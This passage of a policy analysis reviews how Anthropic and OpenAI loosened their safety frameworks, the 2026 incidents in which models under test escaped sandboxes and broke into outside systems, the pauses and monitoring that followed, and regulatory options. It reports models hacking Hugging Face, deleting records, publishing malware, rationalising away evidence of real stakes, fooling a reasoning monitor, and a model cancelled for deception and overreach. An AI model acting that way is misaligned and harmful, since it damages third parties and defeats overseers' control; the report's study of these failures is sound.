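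The same revision made it easier for Anthropic to loosen its restrictions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in a close race.

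On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting past its filters than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it. This argument does address the hazard, but a company that changes a safety standard a week before it first applies needs an unusually good explanation, and ideally the agreement of an outsider.

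In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that its other policies would deal with it. A narrow review can be stronger than a broad one, as the Navy's submarine programme shows. But OpenAI gave no evidence that its models had become less persuasive or that people had become harder to manipulate.

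The 2025 version also has a clause on rivals' releases. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also:

- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the change publicly
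- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The public acknowledgement is a constraint because it would embarrass OpenAI and alert regulators. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, partly because OpenAI itself would decide whether it was met. Once terrorists can get help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI could argue that a second poorly protected model adds little risk. Every other developer could then make the same argument, and the least careful company would lower standards across the industry.

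### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

For two years and five months, Anthropic publicly pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If it couldn't build those safeguards, it would have to pause. The third version of its policy removed the pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its tests were too ambiguous to convince other companies or governments that a threshold mattered. The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the government action it had hoped for had not come. And some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security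 agencies.

A collective action problem lay behind all three: participants acting separately get a worse result than they could get together. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Suppose four developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, or about 4% in total. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if the other three become so much more reckless or powerful that each creates a risk above 1.33%. That could happen if the paused company's customers and best researchers moved to its rivals. It would be less likely if the pause frightened governments into acting. Neither the policy nor the announcement includes an estimate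 of this effect.

Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the pledge before having to stop anything to comply with it.

Anthropic raised one threshold as its models were approaching it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later the new policy set a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic still examined the danger, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but under the new policy its models could become more capable before any rule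 applied.

Removing the pledge was erosion by the test used for the other industries. Anthropic argued that it could not afford to be the only developer to stop, not that AI had become less dangerous. British nuclear regulators would not accept an operator's finances as a reason for less protection, but they can impose the same standard on every operator.

### What replaced the pledge

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a list of safety goals called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. The stricter measures, including protection against theft by most states, are now only recommendations for the industry.

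Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the risk well, in which case it will wait until it handles the risk equally well. These promises don't cover the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but any company can do that without a policy.

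The roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. It had compared the system with the combined efforts of the outside hackers it pays to find weaknesses. But Anthropic chose this goal and judged its own success, and the goal didn't require it to delay a product.

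Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, reacted negatively to the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and later use its exception, or drop it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, partly because relying on the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

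Their main worry is that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it was costly. A report in which Anthropic admits high risk but justifies a release would attract much less attention. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and they argue that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They were less troubled than some critics because they had never thought a pause was likely, though that doubt also reflects poorly on the original pledge.

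On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a harsher criticism, a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic had argued in February that careful companies must stay at the frontier to make it safer, which addresses the charge of racing. A signer could respond that every competitor can justify racing in the same way.

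The table gives the first documented weakening of each company's rules, measured as in the other industries.

| Trigger | Gate or rule | First documented weakening | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct, 2024 | 1 |
| None, though Anthropic had set an example | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Persuasion removed and clause on rivals added, 2025 | 1 |

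In the other four industries, the median was nine years. Part of the difference arises because AI developers publish each new version of their rules, so outsiders can date a change to the day. Outsiders often learned that NASA or BP had relaxed a review only from an accident inquiry years later. AI also changes faster than refineries do, and a rule from 2023 needed some revision by 2025. But both companies gave themselves more freedom to respond to competitors without evidence that their models had become safer.

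### How outsiders scored the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, compared all twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, the kind of checking that revealed the Navy's complacency in the 1980s. Every company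 scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

These figures measure what companies have written down rather than how they behave, so a careful company with a short document would score badly, and a careless one could raise its score by improving its document. The benchmark also came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly reflects their view of what a framework should contain. But their criticism of vague wording doesn't depend on the scoring. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

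*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

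A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still have protected its models. Firms have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But they could have let an independent auditor confirm that the measures existed, as Responsible Care's members eventually had to do. Without such an audit, outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise.

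## What AI developers changed after the 2026 incidents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody died, so the incidents count as near misses. None of the 25 reviews in the older industries followed a near miss alone. Both companies paused some training within weeks, and in September OpenAI cancelled a model's release. But most pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to end them.

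### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

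OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All three happened in tests built by the same outside firm, where a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, two of them by an OpenAI model.

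Some of the incidents caused real harm. One Claude model downloaded user data in bulk from a company and deleted records. In the case that worries Anthropic most, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that a Claude model had published.

Anthropic's first account was too favourable to its models. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

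In the later assessment, Anthropic also found a fourth incident, a January 2026 break-in that the first search had missed. It came to light in August, after Anthropic gathered extra records to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Because this near miss went unnoticed for about seven months, it couldn't prompt anyone to set up a review during that time.

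### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

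The letter's signers asked for the ability to slow down later and did not ask any company to stop, so they gave up little by signing. Even so, most staff didn't sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi, 2026) repeats a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. OpenAI's employees have never used the leverage that got Altman reinstated in 2023 to demand a slower release.

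Some people in the industry thought the letter led directly to the pauses that followed, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The letter can't explain OpenAI's first steps, because the company had already stopped some work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that, right after the break-in, the company halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what else could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

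A second trigger for change was OpenAI's assessment of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Its Preparedness Framework required it to hold back development of such a model until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, but let some training continue.

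OpenAI has described the cause of its changes in different ways. Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both statements can be true, because OpenAI paused training after the break-in and restricted Astra after the test results.

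The most expensive change may be the new monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. It expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. But the rule still relies on staff to act, and some of them may be responsible for finishing the training run.

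OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with 120 chips for such work would run the models on 100 and the monitors on 20, so it would get a sixth less work done than without monitoring. Over a year, that equals stopping the work for two months, over four times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause.

Monitoring is also the change developers are most likely to scale back, because its cost recurs. After a year without break-ins, managers will still see the bill every month, and they could monitor fewer jobs without any outsider noticing.

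OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. A rule written well before the danger appeared had therefore delayed the release of a valuable model and limited its use, but OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough.

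### Anthropic's pauses in August

Axios reported on 19 August, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training, stopping its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models and, briefly, its own tests.

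By the time Anthropic announced the pause, the tests and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk training environments stayed off until staff could review them.

Anthropic used the time to build software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards to commit to stricter rules, such as checking before each test that the environment is sealed. This addressed a gap in its spring reforms.

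Work resumed mainly because Anthropic had better barriers, and less because its models had become safe without them. In a simulation of one kind of faulty test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

The barriers have limits too. Anthropic's new blocking software reliably caught the behaviour when the company tested it on the incidents, but a different monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

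METR is now investigating the four incidents from the outside firm's tests. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. The investigation is a check on Anthropic's account of what happened, but METR had no say in when training restarted.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 25 September OpenAI said it had again paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier it had disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to need to pause again.

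OpenAI later gave a different trigger. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. This happened less than six weeks after OpenAI promised, on 18 August, to build stronger barriers between its models and the internet. But OpenAI was still putting those barriers in place, and the incident seems to have done little harm.

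The Chinese news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause. OpenAI had cut its most advanced training off from the internet. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found several weaknesses, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October.

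On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said they had also found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier. If it had needed the two groups' approval to restart, the pause might have lasted longer.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests the model was unusually deceptive and went beyond what testers had asked without checking with them.

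Of all the decisions in 2026, OpenAI's delay of its latest model came closest to a working release gate. Staff examined the finished model, found a defect and withheld the model from customers, although no accident involving it had forced them to. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was easier because OpenAI had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. By the end of November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had fixed the deception by then, the review worked as it should. But OpenAI never published the "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't meet, so outsiders can't check whether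 GPT-6.2 Astra met the same one.

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the cancellation, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. Without that report, this might have been another successful review with no public record.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company planned to use the time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned, meaning more likely to act as people intend. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company could extend the delay if progress by January is too slow.

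In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also announced a separate pause on releases. Anthropic will not make new frontier models generally available until it has improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves may be a better sign of commitment than the six weeks, because those people can't quickly make up the work they miss.

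Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. He said Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so no written promise obliged it to wait.

The table separates decisions about training from decisions about release.

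| Decision | Stage | Trigger | Length | Main cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause, July–August | Training | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Delayed research, then monitoring | METR and Redwood reviewed the break-in |
| Astra, August | Development and release | Possible Critical rating | Four weeks | Later launch, restricted features | OpenAI promised tests by government agencies and safety groups |
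| Anthropic's pauses, August | Training and testing | Its own break-ins and OpenAI's | Several weeks | Delayed training | METR is investigating the break-ins |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Training | Research model reached the internet | About six days | Delayed training | METR and Redwood later found more flaws |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Deception in OpenAI's own tests | Permanent for that version | A planned October launch | None known |
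| Anthropic's training delay, November | Training | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Later model, staff moved | Evaluators working inside the company |
| Anthropic's release pause, November | Release | Filters that needed improvement | Until they improve | Delayed sales | Evaluators working inside the company |

### Whether near misses were enough

These decisions are strong evidence against the view that companies act only after deaths. Both developers stopped work they considered valuable, although the harm so far had been small. Anthropic even looked for its own break-ins because a competitor had disclosed one.

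In their accounts of three cases, the companies don't attribute their actions to a break-in. Astra's test results triggered an existing rule, GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's tests, and Anthropic says it chose to delay its next model in November. If those accounts are accurate, a company can hold back a model because of what it learns in testing.

The break-ins very likely had some influence on the later decisions, however. Anthropic wrote in August that the July incidents had made better security more urgent than it had previously believed, and security was one of the two reasons for the November delay. The company was also under growing pressure from critics. Less than two weeks before the announcement, the Center for AI Safety had published its statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.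 Amodei is probably right that no new incident forced the delay, but the summer's incidents made it much easier to justify.

The timing of these decisions is another reason for caution. They all came within five months of the first disclosure, and companies in older industries have usually been most careful in the months after a failure. GM, for instance, issued its rush of recalls in 2014 while under scrutiny from Congress. A better test will be whether AI developers accept a costly delay in a year without break-ins.

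Most of the decisions were also one-time acts rather than lasting reviews. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the summer's pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The monitoring rule and the stricter requirements for outside testers are closer to lasting reviews because they apply to every future run or test.

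### What the delays achieved

A short pause can be adequate, since a company might fix a simple fault in days. It matters more whether someone set the conditions for restarting in advance and whether an outsider judged that the company had met them. After the Columbia disaster, an outside group checked whether NASA had met public conditions for flying again, whereas OpenAI's condition for restarting in September was its own confidence.

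The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. By January its researchers should have better methods, so the new model can make up much of the lost time.

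Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so a six-week delay was likely to look small to him.

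The two-to-three-day figure measures how much the delay slows AI progress, not whether it makes Anthropic's next model safer. If the company uses the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But if the figure is right, the delay gives governments and other companies little extra time to prepare.

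The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much either. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed less worried, because Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. They may have been reacting partly to rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise doesn't prove they approved of the delay. Still, a company has less reason to fear slowing down again if its shares rose the first time.

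### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, eight days after restarting training, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reports both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

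The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited in, because details of a security flaw could help an attacker. But METR was one of the few outside organisations able to check OpenAI's account of its safety. Its work depends partly on employees telling it about problems, and the dismissals give them more reason to hesitate. Anthropic's agreement with METR reduces this risk by permitting employees in advance to share confidential information.

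## Laws, liability, outside evaluators and coordination as substitutes for a disaster

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause and resume. Laws, liability, outside evaluators and agreements between competitors could take some of those decisions away from them, or make a strict review worthwhile before a disaster.

### Two changes that make the gate pay

In the earlier example, a firm with $20 billion in assets skipped a $50 million release gate because the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000, so the gate would save it only $20 million on average.

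Suppose the law makes the firm insure against the whole $100 billion that a disaster would cost society. For each release, an insurer that accepts the same risk estimate would charge about $100 million without the gate and almost nothing with it, so the gate would save the firm about $100 million.

A rule that binds every competitor reduces the cost instead. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million is business lost to rivals while the product is delayed, and the other $10 million pays for the review itself. If rivals have to wait too, the gate costs $10 million and still saves $20 million.

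| Change | Gate saves the firm | Gate costs the firm | Firm adopts the gate if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $50 million | 1 in 400 |
| Full insurance | $100 million | $50 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Rule for all firms | $20 million | $10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both | $100 million | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Either change alone gives the firm enough reason to adopt the gate at a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the firm has the same incentive as society only with both. The firm's rivals gain what it loses to them, so if customers lose little by switching, the gate costs society only $10 million and is worth having whenever the risk is above 1 in 10,000.

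### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to its source code. It can then tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

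A fine can change the firm's calculation even if no disaster happens. The firm in the example needs another $30 million of expected loss before the gate is worth its cost. If it had yearly sales of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, so a 2% chance of that fine for skipping the review would add the missing $30 million.

But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the release goes ahead if officials do nothing. Before 1962, American drug companies could also go ahead if officials did nothing, but they had to wait 60 days first. The Commission also has few staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

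The summer's break-ins were the Commission's first test. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. OpenAI and Anthropic then handed over documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

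A second round of questions covered how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The last answers arrived on 24 November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission hasn't found either company in breach of the law.

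The main legal obstacle is that the act exempts research, testing and development. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the act very clearly doesn't apply to testing. In the same article, an unnamed Commission official replies that it does once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, and that Hugging Face has European customers.

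The official's argument might be enough to punish the companies, but it makes a poor safety rule because the Commission could act only after an escape. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. That argument would do more to prevent accidents, since a company can fail to assess a risk long before a model escapes, but it also conflicts more directly with the exemption.

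The EU has already loosened another part of the act by postponing the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, and for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2028. Supporters argued that technical standards weren't ready, which may be a good practical reason for the delay but isn't evidence that the danger had fallen.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report such risks. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect a decision about a $50 million gate.

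SB 53 is more useful for helping outsiders see when a company has weakened its rules, although they can't prevent it. A company that makes a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law covers near misses poorly. It requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but most categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company might not have to report that its model broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt.

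New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates a state office to oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the act closer to California's law. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024.

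Both states therefore passed laws on frontier AI without a disaster, but only after removing the bans, which were the provisions most like a release gate. This gives some support to the view that strict reviews are adopted only after people die, although opponents of the bans also argued that nobody could say in advance which risks were unreasonable.

Congress could still override the state laws. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees.

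### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer would need a regulator's approval before it released a powerful model. Sam Altman suggested such a regulator to the Senate in May 2023. Two years later, he told senators that requiring such approval would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 revive much of the idea. Government agencies, or testers they license, would have to examine frontier models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Covering internal use would avoid the EU's problem with its research exemption. Amodei suggested that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

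A regulator of AI would have much worse evidence than the FDA. Drug companies can compare deaths among patients who take a drug with deaths among patients who don't, but nobody has an equivalent trial for the chance that a model will help start a pandemic or escape human control. Lifland accepts that, given the state of the science, regulators would have to make contested judgements, but he still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

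Poor evidence is also an argument for licensing. Challenger's engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous, whereas a licence requires the developer to prove that a model is safe, so the model stays unreleased if the tests are ambiguous.

A more practical difficulty is that a review could take longer than the time between model releases. In 1962, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review a drug, whereas OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra within three months. A regulator could limit the delay by examining a developer's safeguards once and then reviewing only models that are significantly more capable. The regulator would need many more experts than the EU has.

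### Liability and insurance

Courts can already make a company pay for harm it causes through carelessness. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 why this works badly for a firm that lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay in full. If a firm has only $20 billion, for example, liability gives it no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $20 billion one, because it would lose everything it has in either case.

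The largest AI developers are worth much more than $20 billion, so a disaster as large as the one in the example might not bankrupt them. The worst disasters people worry about would bankrupt them, and some would leave no court able to award damages. Victims might also struggle to prove that a particular model or careless act caused their loss.

Insurance can help because an insurer has a reason to check on a firm before an accident. Boiler insurance is the classic example. Steam boilers often exploded in the 19th century, and in 1857 a group of engineers and businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, began discussing whether insurers could prevent explosions by inspecting boilers. In April 1865 boilers on the steamboat Sultana exploded, and more than 1,100 people died. The next year the group founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sent inspectors to the boilers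 it covered.

Suppose a boiler has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion costs $50,000. The insurer expects to pay $100 a year for that boiler. A $20 inspection that halves the risk would cut the expected payout by $50.

The insurer is also less likely than an owner to grow complacent. An owner with one such boiler would usually go decades without an explosion and might decide that inspections were pointless. An insurer covering 5,000 such boilers would expect ten explosions a year without inspections and five with them, so it could see what the inspections achieved.

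AI developers are harder to insure than boiler owners because there are only a handful of them and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base a price on. If an insurer put the risk at 1 in 5,000, it would charge $20 million for full cover, and the firm would still skip the safety review. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

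A developer might not want full cover anyway. Boiler owners had good reason to buy insurance, because an explosion could destroy their own factories. But the firm in the example would pay $100 million for a policy when it expects to lose only $20 million without one. Most of the payout would go to people it could never have compensated. Governments would therefore have to make the insurance compulsory.

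The amount of insurance is another problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and share any accident costs above that coverage, which provides about $16 billion in total. If the firm in the example had $16 billion of cover on top of its own $20 billion, the gate would save it $36 million, still less than the $50 million cost. Insurance on this scale would have to work alongside a rule for all firms.

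The nuclear scheme's requirement that every operator contribute after a serious accident at any reactor is worth copying, because it gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run. Congress also passed the scheme before any major accident at an American commercial reactor. But it did so partly to encourage companies to build reactors, and it capped what they would have to pay.

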